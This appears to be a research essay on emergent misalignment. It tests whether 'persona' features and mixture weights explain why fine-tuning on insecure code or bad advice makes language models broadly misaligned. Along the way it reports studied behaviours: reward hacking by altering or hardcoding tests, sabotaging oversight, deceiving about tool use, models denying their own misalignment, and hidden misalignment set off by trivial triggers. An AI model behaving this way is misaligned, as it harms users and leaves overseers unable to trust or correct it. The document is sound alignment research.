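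The differences between characters' average answers grew by 70% on average after training on insecure code, which is odd if the model has become worse at telling characters apart. Costa and Vicente connect this growth to the extreme answers, since two characters who once answered 2 and 3 may now answer 0 and 5. Those answers could be less nuanced, but they are further apart than before.

### Fewer dimensions for telling characters apart

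Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B. They recorded an activation for each of 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions effectively account for the variation between them. Their measure is the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If four components have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If their variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, it drops to about 1.5, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

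If training moved every character the same fraction of the way towards a villain, the ratio would stay the same, because the whole set of activations would only shift and shrink evenly. At the final layer, however, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the copy trained on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the copy trained on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two copies differed by only about half a percentage point.

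This is modest evidence for collapse. It comes from one training run per condition, and both fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-235B had become much less coherent in open-ended answers, falling from 99 out of 100 to 51 after training on insecure code and 46 after secure code. Reweighting could also lower the ratio if some characters moved further towards the villain than others, because the variation would then be concentrated along the villain direction. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that reweighting can be more complex than an equal shift of every character.

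### What a weight means after the characters change

If fine-tuning changed the characters themselves, it would be hard to interpret any persona direction as a weight. Suppose that before fine-tuning the villain has a weight of 10% and gives harmful answers 80% of the time, while the Assistant gives them 2% of the time. The model as a whole gives harmful answers 9.8% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate is 45%. If the characters have not changed, the villain's weight must have risen to 55%. But the rate would also be 45% if the villain's weight were still 10% and the Assistant now gave harmful answers 41% of the time.

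Researchers can't tell from a higher projection on the villain direction alone whether the model is giving more weight to the villain, because the altered Assistant may have a higher projection too. If it does, any rule they worked out on the original model for converting projections into weights would give the wrong weights.

Researchers could redefine the characters by prompting the fine-tuned model to play each one, and then estimate weights within that model. This might work, but each new weight would be a share of different components. A change from 10% to 55% would not mean that the villain had gained 45 points, because the villains before and after fine-tuning would be different characters with the same name. Researchers therefore have to run one of the five tests for a mixture weight, whether the components stay fixed, before they compare weights across fine-tuning.

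Costa and Vicente accept that collapse does not exclude reweighting. The model might shift towards darker characters and also become worse at playing all of them. Separate evidence supports a shift of this kind, though it involves more than one character. Wang and colleagues had already found several misaligned-persona features in GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

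Those results show that existing features strongly influence misalignment, but they don't show that the characters stayed intact. Without role-play, Costa and Vicente's models gave some answers that are hard to explain as the model selecting a villain. The original models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. Three of them gave care and fairness low scores when playing eight toxic characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. After training on insecure code, the same three models kept their high scores for care and fairness, and their other scores rose. The average answer of a mixture should lie roughly between the averages of its components, so adding these villains to the Assistant should have lowered its scores for care and fairness. The models may only have come to prefer high numbers, in which case the scores would be little evidence about characters.

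### A villain who believes itself good

Someone who thinks these models are mixtures of characters can explain the inverted-persona models by adding a third character, who gives harmful advice but believes it is good. This is reasonable, because people who spread prejudice or dangerous advice seldom describe themselves as harmful, and the training text must contain many of them. The ordering of the models is then no longer a problem, since the security model could have gained weight on this third character and the financial model on a villain who admits to being bad.

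A lying character would fit the results equally well. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code would presumably deny it, choose the description of the aligned AI and disown the harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish a liar from a character who is sincerely mistaken, so the results don't favor either.

The freedom to add characters is a serious drawback, because with two yes-or-no behaviours, four characters can reproduce any possible combination of rates. The table gives weights for three imaginary models. "Admits" means the character calls itself misaligned.

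| Character | 30% harmful, always admits | 30% harmful, never admits | Never harmful, always admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, admits | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, denies | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Harmless, admits | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, denies | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The last column describes a bizarre model that never does any harm but always says that it is misaligned. The four characters fit this model as easily as they fit the other models. With ten yes-or-no behaviours, 1,024 characters would fit every possible result. Adding a character, such as a zealot who thinks every moral rule is sacred, can also explain the answers about morality.

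Marks and colleagues also suggest that when a model contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, it is trying to play a coherent Assistant and failing, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This is plausible for arithmetic. But if a model's inconsistent self-description can count as a new character, and its unstable answers as bad acting, very few observations could count against the persona selection model.

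In the discussion of the post by Marks and colleagues, the critic of their account of insecure code said that surprising predictions made in advance would be much more valuable than explanations of known results. Researchers could make such a prediction using the villain who believes itself good. They could prompt the original Qwen to play this character, record its reply probabilities on several hundred questions, and use half of the questions to estimate the character's weight in the security model. The same weight should then predict the security model's replies to the other half, including its replies about itself.

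Researchers could also try to predict which new datasets will produce inverted-persona models. Weckauff and colleagues do not know what property of the data separates these models from the others. Concealment alone does not seem to explain the difference. Insecure code hides its flaws from the user, but so does the bad medical advice, and the model trained on that advice readily identifies as misaligned.

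## Whether misaligned-persona features track and cause misalignment

A persona feature could be worth measuring even if it doesn't correspond to a fixed villainous character. If it becomes more active as a model becomes more misaligned, developers could use it as a warning sign, and if suppressing it improves the model's behavior, they could use it to correct misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that seems to meet both conditions. Later studies of open-weight models found similar features, but also several results that are hard to reconcile with the idea that such a feature measures the weight a model gives to a character.

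### The search for the toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each of these fields they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. They then gave each copy 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every incorrect dataset made the model misaligned, and none of the correct ones did.

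To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned copies on the same prompts and calculated how much the average activation of each of the 2.1 million latents had risen. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, averaged over nine misaligned copies, and steered the original model with each one. For the 40 that most increased misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and kept the strongest that left at most 10% of replies incoherent. This procedure left ten latents, and subtracting them also reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Latents are numbered from the largest increase to the smallest, and #10, the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect of the ten. Most of the others are associated with sarcasm, and the rest with fiction or first-person narrative.

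Wang and colleagues selected these latents for their effect on misalignment, so the effect itself is unsurprising. It is more informative that the same latents affect misalignment in copies of the model fine-tuned on very different data.

Good evidence also links latent #10 to characters. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Among real jailbreak prompts, its peak activation was higher for a prompt describing a transgressive persona than for another kind of jailbreak about 93% of the time. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the latent, the model wrote like a comically evil character.

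### Whether the latent orders models by degree

The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. It may not indicate which of two misaligned models is worse, though, and the copies trained on bad advice were too similar in their degree of misalignment to test this well.

In other experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct and incorrect answers mixed in different proportions, and the misaligned-persona latent's activation rose with the share of incorrect answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheat on automated tests by altering them, skipping them or hardcoding the answers, a form of reward hacking. The latent's activation was higher in this model than in copies trained on secure code and lower than in the broadly misaligned copies, as one would expect of a mildly misaligned model.

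The latent's activation tracked misalignment somewhat less closely after a misaligned model was repaired with further training. Thirty-five training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The latent's activation fell in both cases, but after the health training it stayed above its original level, so two models can have almost the same misalignment score and different activations.

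Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, including harmless data, sometimes produced moderate to high misalignment scores even though latent #10 stayed fairly inactive. These models were also incoherent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of their garbled replies looked malicious by chance. When they excluded the incoherent models, less than 1% of replies were misaligned. For the incoherent models, the latent may therefore have been a better measure of misalignment than the score.

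So the activation of latent #10 roughly orders models by how misaligned they are, at least when they differ a lot. The evidence doesn't show that a given increase in activation always corresponds to the same increase in misalignment.

### The rise before any measured misalignment

Latent #10 can become more active in models that show no measured misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, but Wang and colleagues measured 0% misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and not until 75% for code. The reward-hacking model also scored 0% misalignment, although its latent #10 activation was raised.

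One explanation is that the model had begun to give a small weight to a toxic character. If that character has a weight of 0.1% and always answers harmfully, only about one reply in a thousand will be harmful, and a test could easily miss it. Measuring the weight in log-odds would make such small changes much easier to see, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is as large on that scale as a rise from 1% to about 50%. The data fit this explanation but don't yet rule out others.

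Alternatively, the latent might represent recognition of bad content, with no change in what the model is inclined to do. This is plausible because the latent is also active on passages that users have flagged as offensive. However, the original and fine-tuned models received the same 44 prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the increase. If the latent does represent recognition, training must have made the model more sensitive to whatever was sinister in the prompts. The latents did separate aligned from misaligned models better on these prompts than on ordinary instructions. Greater sensitivity would produce this pattern, but so would a villainous persona that suggestive questions bring out.

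The remaining possibility is that the model was already misaligned in ways the 44 prompts did not reveal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that this can happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful replies. On eight standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. Even models trained on 5% insecure code sometimes gave misaligned answers under this prompt.

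The trigger doesn't have to involve code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training did not change its accuracy on a truthfulness test unrelated to fish.

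Other tests of Wang and colleagues' own models also indicate that the early rise in latent #10 was probably not a false alarm. The reward-hacking GPT-4o was more likely than a control to claim results from tools it couldn't use, to sabotage oversight and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. As the share of insecure code increased, a test for code vulnerabilities exceeded its baseline before the tests of broader misbehaviour did. But the mixtures are not strictly comparable, because Dubiński and colleagues diluted the bad code with chat, while Wang and colleagues diluted it with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also measured only behaviour, so the latent's rise and the hidden misbehaviour may have different causes.

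The test could be insensitive and the weight on a villain could also be small. If the model starts with a small weight on that character, a prompt that resembles the bad training data could act as further evidence for it. In the models trained on 20% insecure code, the Python instruction multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70. In a mixture of characters, a few sentences of evidence can raise the odds that much. But the same jump would occur if there were only one Assistant and it had been trained to misbehave whenever a request resembled its coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which depend on apparently trivial cues.

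One of their findings counts against the idea that a single villain gains weight as the amount of bad data grows. If that happened while the components stayed fixed, the misalignment rate should rise on every question that the villain answers worse than the Assistant. Under the coding prompt, the average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked and then fell. They trained six models on each of three data mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

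Researchers could better distinguish recognition from disposition by measuring latent #10 in a model trained on 5% insecure code, with and without the coding prompt, and then steering the latent back down to its original level. If the model still gave misaligned answers at the same rate under the coding prompt, the latent's increase would have been a by-product rather than a cause of those answers.

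### Different latents produce different misbehaviour

A single score for misalignment hides differences in what the models do. Wang and colleagues therefore tested them on a wider set of prompts and recorded separate rates for behaviours such as recommending illegal acts and giving factually wrong answers. They call this set of rates a misalignment profile.

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent (#31) did. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were less likely to give incorrect answers and more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of behavior matched the pattern produced by steering with any one latent.

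Which latents became active also depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice activated two sarcasm latents (#31 and #55), and subtly wrong advice activated one associated with understatement (#249). Latent #55 has the greatest effect on how often the model gives absurd answers, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. This comparison used one model per dataset, so it is only suggestive.

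The reward-hacking results show the same division. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 increased sabotage of oversight and false claims about impossible facts, but not deception about tools. Steering with a separate "deception" latent did increase deception about tools. Higher activation of latent #10 may be a good warning that reward hacking has had wider effects, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

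One could interpret each latent as a character, such as a toxic persona or a sarcastic adviser, and each fine-tuned model as a weighted mixture of several characters. Latent #10 would then measure at most the weight of one misaligned character among several, so a model could become more misaligned while that measurement stayed the same. Similarly, the inverted-persona models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

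### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

The ten latents came from a comparison with models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) avoided this by extracting directions from an ordinary model before any harmful training. Nadaf is the sole author and tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the study includes more controls than most of its kind.

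He had the model answer questions in medicine, finance, sports and code under a neutral system prompt. He then fed each answer back to the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once with a prompt that described someone who gives careful guidance. The answer's tokens were identical in both passes, so the difference in their average activation can't come from the answer's content. Ordinary difference-of-means directions don't control for content in this way. The method shows only that the activations carry information about the kind of speaker the model has been told to expect, not that the model would behave recklessly.

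For each field, Nadaf took the four directions that accounted for most of these differences. These directions and all their combinations form a subspace. The subspaces from the four fields overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random subspaces of the same size. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. The model therefore appears to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer partly in the same way, with some of that similarity due to writing style.

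### Removing and injecting the persona subspace

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. At three layers, he removed the persona subspace from every activation $h$ during training:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so $QQ^\top h$ is the part of $h$ in that subspace. For a single direction $v$, the operation subtracts $(h \cdot v)v$, which sets the projection onto $v$ to zero. He switched the operation off before testing.

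Removing the persona subspace reduced the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from 27.7% to none out of 2,100. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The persona subspace overlapped considerably with the Assistant Axis, so the removal might have worked by disturbing the Assistant. Nadaf tested this by taking out the overlap and repeating the experiment, and the rate was still zero.

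Removing the persona directions is a larger intervention than removing the random ones, which weakens the random control. Both subspaces have four dimensions, but four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space normally contain very little of an activation, and the persona directions contain much more. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run a control matched for how much the model uses the directions.

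A bigger difficulty is that the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Fine-tuning normally makes it give reckless financial advice on 90.2% of the relevant questions, but with the subspace removed during training the figure was 0%. Nadaf had required in advance that the narrow behaviour fall by no more than 5 percentage points, so his test failed. If the model learned nothing from the bad data, it had nothing to generalise to other topics. Nadaf also notes that he measured the narrow and broad behaviour with the same alignment score, so anything that makes all of the model's answers safer must reduce both. Removing the subspace may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, including the reckless financial adviser in the training data.

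In at least some models, it seems possible to separate broad misalignment from the narrow task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could be used both to cause misalignment in the original model and to reduce it in a fine-tuned one. While fine-tuning on bad data, they penalised any movement of these latents in the harmful direction relative to a frozen copy of the original. Across six datasets, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. The narrow task was itself to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, so this result is much more selective than Nadaf's.

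Nadaf also ran the opposite test, adding the leading persona direction to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad financial advice. The dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
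| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers in the table were coherent. At a dose of 0.5, not included in the table, fewer than 5% were, so the misalignment rate at that dose means little. The direction can produce misalignment without any harmful training, and at the highest dose in the table it produces more misalignment than fine-tuning did.

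Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model while it generated text had a much smaller effect, eliminating 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace may matter more for learning the disposition than for expressing it, or removal may be less effective after training.

### Inference and accumulation

Nadaf uses these experiments to compare two explanations of why training on a narrow task has broad effects. In the inference account, which closely resembles the persona selection model, the language model treats the training data as evidence about their author and revises a representation of the author that it uses in every field. In the accumulation account, training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

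In the inference account, a persona feature is the obvious candidate for the quantity that the evidence changes. A result from Wang and colleagues supports this. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured its loss on each dataset, which is the average negative log-probability of the answers' tokens. The loss rose on nearly every set of correct advice and fell on every set of incorrect advice, so the steered model gives bad advice a higher probability than the original does. If the steered model is a fair stand-in for the toxic character, the bad advice is evidence for that character in the ordinary Bayesian sense. The result also means that training can reduce the loss immediately by activating the latent, even if the model draws no conclusion about the author.

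A shared persona subspace exists before fine-tuning, which also fits the inference account, as do the effects of removing and injecting it. But a defender of accumulation can accept that the subspace already existed and still argue that training uses it because it helps with the narrow task, and that its effects elsewhere are side effects.

To find a sharper difference, Nadaf examined the first training step on insecure code and on the same code with an educational purpose. He calculated how much each step would raise the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, relative to aligned answers. This effect was larger for the insecure version in 69% of 75 groups of questions, as the inference account predicts. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and a first step on ordinary harmless chat had a larger effect than one on insecure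 code. Most of the initial effect therefore has nothing to do with the intentions of the code's author, as Nadaf concedes to the accumulation account.

The trained models' behaviour did not show the predicted difference either. If the educational purpose explains away the evidence of malice, models trained on the educational version should have been less misaligned than those trained on insecure code. They gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models.

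The last comparison varies how many fields the bad data cover. Someone who gives bad advice about medicine, finance, sports and code is more likely to be generally malicious or reckless than someone who gives bad advice about finance alone. The inference account therefore predicts more misalignment from about 230,000 tokens of bad data covering four fields than from the same amount covering one. Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

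| Model | Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad data from all four fields together | 128.2 nats |
| Four single-field models, with their weight changes added together | 115.6 nats |
| Trained on harmless data from four fields | 115.2 nats |

The model trained on all four fields gained about 12.6 nats more than the combination of single-field models, and about 13 nats more than the harmless control. The comparison with the harmless control shows that variety alone accounts for most of the rise.

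The evidence that variety makes misalignment worse is too weak to settle the matter, because it depends on one choice of measure in one model. Training also raised the log-probability of aligned answers. When Nadaf subtracted that rise, the model trained on all four fields scored 9.2 nats below the combined model instead of above it. In free answers, the four-field model's misalignment rate was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-field models, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%.

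### Villain features and villain documents

Vetter and colleagues tested persona features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security answers with models fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. They then steered the models with 126 features that had changed and whose descriptions sounded relevant, and 25 of these features caused coherent misalignment.

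Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature produced the highest misalignment rate, 62%, while fine-tuning that model on bad data produced at most 35%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the most effective single feature produced only 16%, less than fine-tuning on any of the three bad datasets did. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so strong steering alone is not enough to cause it.

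These features also produced different kinds of misalignment. Of the three strongest in Gemma 2, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid moralising about gender, and the third to rhetoric about mobilising the masses. Wang and colleagues likewise found that different features had separate misalignment profiles.

Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents for the origin of the features. The documents that activated them most included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If a feature represents a villain, one might expect training on the documents that activate it most to make the model villainous.

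Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 documents most relevant to each of 23 features. This made the feature more active in 21 cases, but the models produced no clear, coherent misalignment, and many of their outputs resembled web pages. They then took documents for three of the features, cleaned them up and paired them with suitable user prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When they had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and replies based on the same documents, misalignment rose to as much as 10.8%, with 5% incoherence. Synthetic data based on random documents had less effect, so both the subject matter and the format contributed to the misalignment.

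These results suggest that a feature can be active either because the text contains a villain or because the Assistant is the villain. A novel about a murderer should activate such a feature without making the narrator a murderer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role, which would explain why examples formatted as conversations are more effective. If so, researchers cannot tell from an increase in the feature's activation alone whether the Assistant has changed. They would also need to know which speaker the model associates with the feature.

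### Why a cause need not be a weight

A system prompt instruction to be evil would pass most of the causal tests in these studies. Adding it causes misalignment, deleting it removes the misalignment, and a random prompt of the same length does neither. But the instruction is at most evidence that raises the weight the model gives to an evil character, not the weight itself. A feature might likewise affect which character the model chooses, or it might represent a trait that changes how every character behaves.

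To be a weight, the feature would also have to determine how much of the output is the character's text. The causal evidence is weakest on this point. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned when they continued training, even with the penalty on their chosen latents still in place. Their follow-up experiments suggest that the model had begun to use other features or layers. If the penalized latents had determined the villain's weight, holding them down should have kept the weight down however long training lasted. Steering with these latents both caused and suppressed misalignment, but that does not show that misalignment depends on them alone.

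The results from Vetter and colleagues raise a similar problem. The features that increased most during bad fine-tuning were not those with the greatest effect under steering. The features best at causing misalignment were also not always good at removing it, and the top features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned models across the different fields. If a feature is the weight a model gives to the villain responsible for its behaviour, turning the feature down should remove misalignment whenever turning it up causes it. These failures could also mean that the models had learned to play different villains.

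In the log-odds view, equal increases in dose add equal amounts to the log-odds of a misaligned answer. Nadaf's doses allow a rough check of this. As the dose rises from 0.15 to 0.30 in three equal steps, the log-odds rise by about 3.0, then 1.4, then 1.2. The first figure depends on only a handful of misaligned answers, and averaging over questions can distort the slope, but the table still doesn't support a constant effect per unit of dose.

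Steering a model away from a persona direction during training can even increase misalignment. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which doing this while fine-tuning a 7B model raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. The experiment used one training run per condition, but it illustrates how the effect of a direction can depend on when researchers intervene and how the rest of the network responds.

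Some of the evidence looks like competition between characters. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in a Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7% by increasing a feature for text in which the model claims to be an assistant, without directly suppressing any villain feature. A mixture of characters would behave this way, but a general increase in politeness could also have reduced the rate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the villain features while increasing the assistant feature, and check whether the remaining harmful answers came from the same villain or a milder one.

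## Whether partial activation gives alternating characters or a blend

If researchers turn a villain feature halfway down and some harmful answers remain, the same villain may be appearing less often, or a milder villain may be appearing every time. A mixture of fixed characters, which averages their probabilities, gives the first result. The second is closer to a blend, which averages their log-probabilities. Counting harmful answers can't separate the two, and yes-or-no answers can't show whether there are two characters at all. But a mixture and a blend lead to different predictions when a question allows a compromise.

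### A compromise between two characters

Suppose a reply can begin with one of three tokens. Character A gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and character B gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The middle token is a compromise that neither character uses often. A mixture with weight $\lambda$ on A gives each token the probability $\lambda p_A + (1-\lambda)p_B$. A blend gives it

$$\frac{p_A^{\lambda}\; p_B^{\,1-\lambda}}{Z}$$

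where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the numerators are 0.095, 0.09 and 0.095, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34.

| $\lambda$ | Mixture | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only B) | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.23, 0.09, 0.68 | 0.07, 0.22, 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.455, 0.09, 0.455 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.68, 0.09, 0.23 | 0.71, 0.22, 0.07 |
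| 1 (only A) | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 |

The compromise token has a probability of 0.09 at every mixture weight, but its probability more than triples in the equal blend. This happens because a blend sharply lowers the probability of any token that either character is unlikely to use, including A's most likely token, which B almost never uses, and B's most likely token, which A almost never uses.

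A blend doesn't always produce compromises, though. If each character gave its own favourite token a probability of 0.989 and the middle token only 0.001, an equal blend would give the middle token about 0.5%. Nearly all replies would then begin with one favourite or the other, as in a mixture. Researchers therefore need to know how each character answers at full strength before they can interpret answers at partial strength.

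### How the difference grows over a whole answer

In a mixture, one character writes the whole text, so each token is evidence about which character it is. Suppose that each character keeps the probabilities above for every token of a ten-token answer, whatever came before. If the first token is the one A is most likely to write, the odds of A rise from 1:1 to 90:1, so A is almost certainly writing the answer. The probabilities for the second token become 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. A blend gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34 at every position.

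A third rule, which is easy to confuse with a mixture, is to average the two characters' probabilities at every token, giving each character a fixed weight of one half. The first token would have the same probabilities as in the mixture. But B would have as much influence as A over the second token even if the first token clearly came from A, so the text would switch between characters as it went along.

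| Rule | Typical ten-token answer | Answers that contain both favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | About nine of one favourite and one compromise | 10% |
| Fixed average at every token | About 4.5 of each favourite and one compromise | 99.5% |
| Blend | About 3.4 of each favourite and 3.2 compromises | 97% |

What a character says also depends on the text so far. If a model blends two characters, A and B, and its first sentence happens to sound like A, the second sentence becomes more likely to sound like A too. With enough of this feedback, the finished answers could fall into two groups even though the model blended the characters at every token. Two groups of answers would still be good evidence that the model ends up as one character or the other, but not that it was already one of them at the start.

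### Why steering near the output produces a blend

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* studies a model with no layers after the steered one. Each context has a vector $h$, and a matrix $W$ turns it into a score for every token. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ raises the score of token $z$ by $\alpha\, w_z \cdot v$, where $w_z$ is that token's row of $W$. The final step exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, so the new probabilities are

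$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha\, w_z \cdot v}}{Z_\alpha}$$

This is the exponential factor mentioned earlier, and each token has its own.

If $v$ is a difference of means, the exponent has a simple meaning. A token's score in a context is its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average score over B's texts from the average over A's texts therefore gives

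$$M(z) = \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ in A's texts} - \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ in B's texts}$$

plus a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. In the three-token example, $M$ is 4.5 for A's favourite, 0 for the compromise and −4.5 for B's favourite. Starting from B and steering towards A with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$p_B\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{\alpha} = p_A^{\alpha}\; p_B^{\,1-\alpha}$$

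before rescaling, which is the formula for a blend with $\lambda = \alpha$. Halfway steering gives exactly 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. At $\alpha$ = 2, the formula gives A's favourite a probability of 99.9%, so the model becomes an exaggerated version of A. No mixture of A and B can do this, because A's weight cannot exceed one.

The paper proves that, in this simplified model, the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall as the steering gets stronger. Only the tokens with the largest $M$ keep rising. The compromise token's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.32 and then falls back to 0.09. In a mixture of two fixed characters, a token's probability can't peak in between if A's weight rises steadily with the steering strength, because it moves in a straight line from B's value to A's.

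Experiments on language models from several families showed the same peaks when the models were steered towards concepts such as "evil". This is some of the best evidence that steering blends next-token predictions. However, the plotted tokens were among the most probable at a strength of 200, and the peaks may be weak evidence about gentle steering between two coherent characters. Mixtures of three or more characters can also produce such peaks. In the earlier example of a ghost, a novelist and the Assistant, the novelist gains weight and then loses it as the model moves from one end of the axis to the other.

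### What the later layers can change

Researchers usually steer a middle layer, which leaves many layers to respond. In that case the scores come from

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\, W^\top$$

where LN is the normalisation step and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add in response to the steering. $R(\alpha)$ doesn't have to grow in proportion to $\alpha$. A later layer might ignore a small push and respond fully to a larger one, so that the model switched abruptly from B to A without passing through anything in between.

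The later layers could also turn the push into a mixture. Starting from B, and measuring scores relative to the compromise, an equal mixture requires the score of A's favourite to rise by 3.8 and the score of B's favourite to fall by 0.7. Reaching A completely requires a rise of 4.5 and a fall of 4.5. Adding multiples of one vector at the output changes the two scores in a fixed ratio, so it can't produce both pairs of changes, but nonlinear layers could. The algebra therefore predicts a blend only where the later layers respond almost linearly.

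*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, with normalisation, the scores under extremely strong steering depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. The terms that the simplified model neglects also affect how much of the character appears. In that model, more steering always makes the target concept more likely, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a trait peaked at moderate strength, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily.

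### Evidence for mixing from tasks

The clearest evidence that language models can mix comes from a 2024 experiment on tasks rather than characters. Xiong and colleagues proposed treating a model's output as approximately a mixture over tasks, though they call this an over-simplification. Their small GPT-2 divided its probability among tasks in proportion to each task's share of the examples, while larger models favoured some tasks.

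When the prompt contained 20 examples each of addition answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B divided most of its probability among the four correct answers in shares of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. Among Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally matched the prompt's proportions more closely.

These results are easier to explain as a mixture than as a blend. Suppose a model doing either of two tasks gives that task's correct answer 99% of the time, the other task's answer 0.01% of the time, and irrelevant answers the remaining 0.99%. An equal mixture of the two tasks gives irrelevant answers about 1% of the time. An equal blend gives them about a third of the time, because they have a small probability under both tasks, while each task's correct answer has almost none under the other. Irrelevant answers had very little probability in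 one experiment, where the tasks were to copy either of two numbers or add them, but a lot in another, which asked for the first or last letter of a word.

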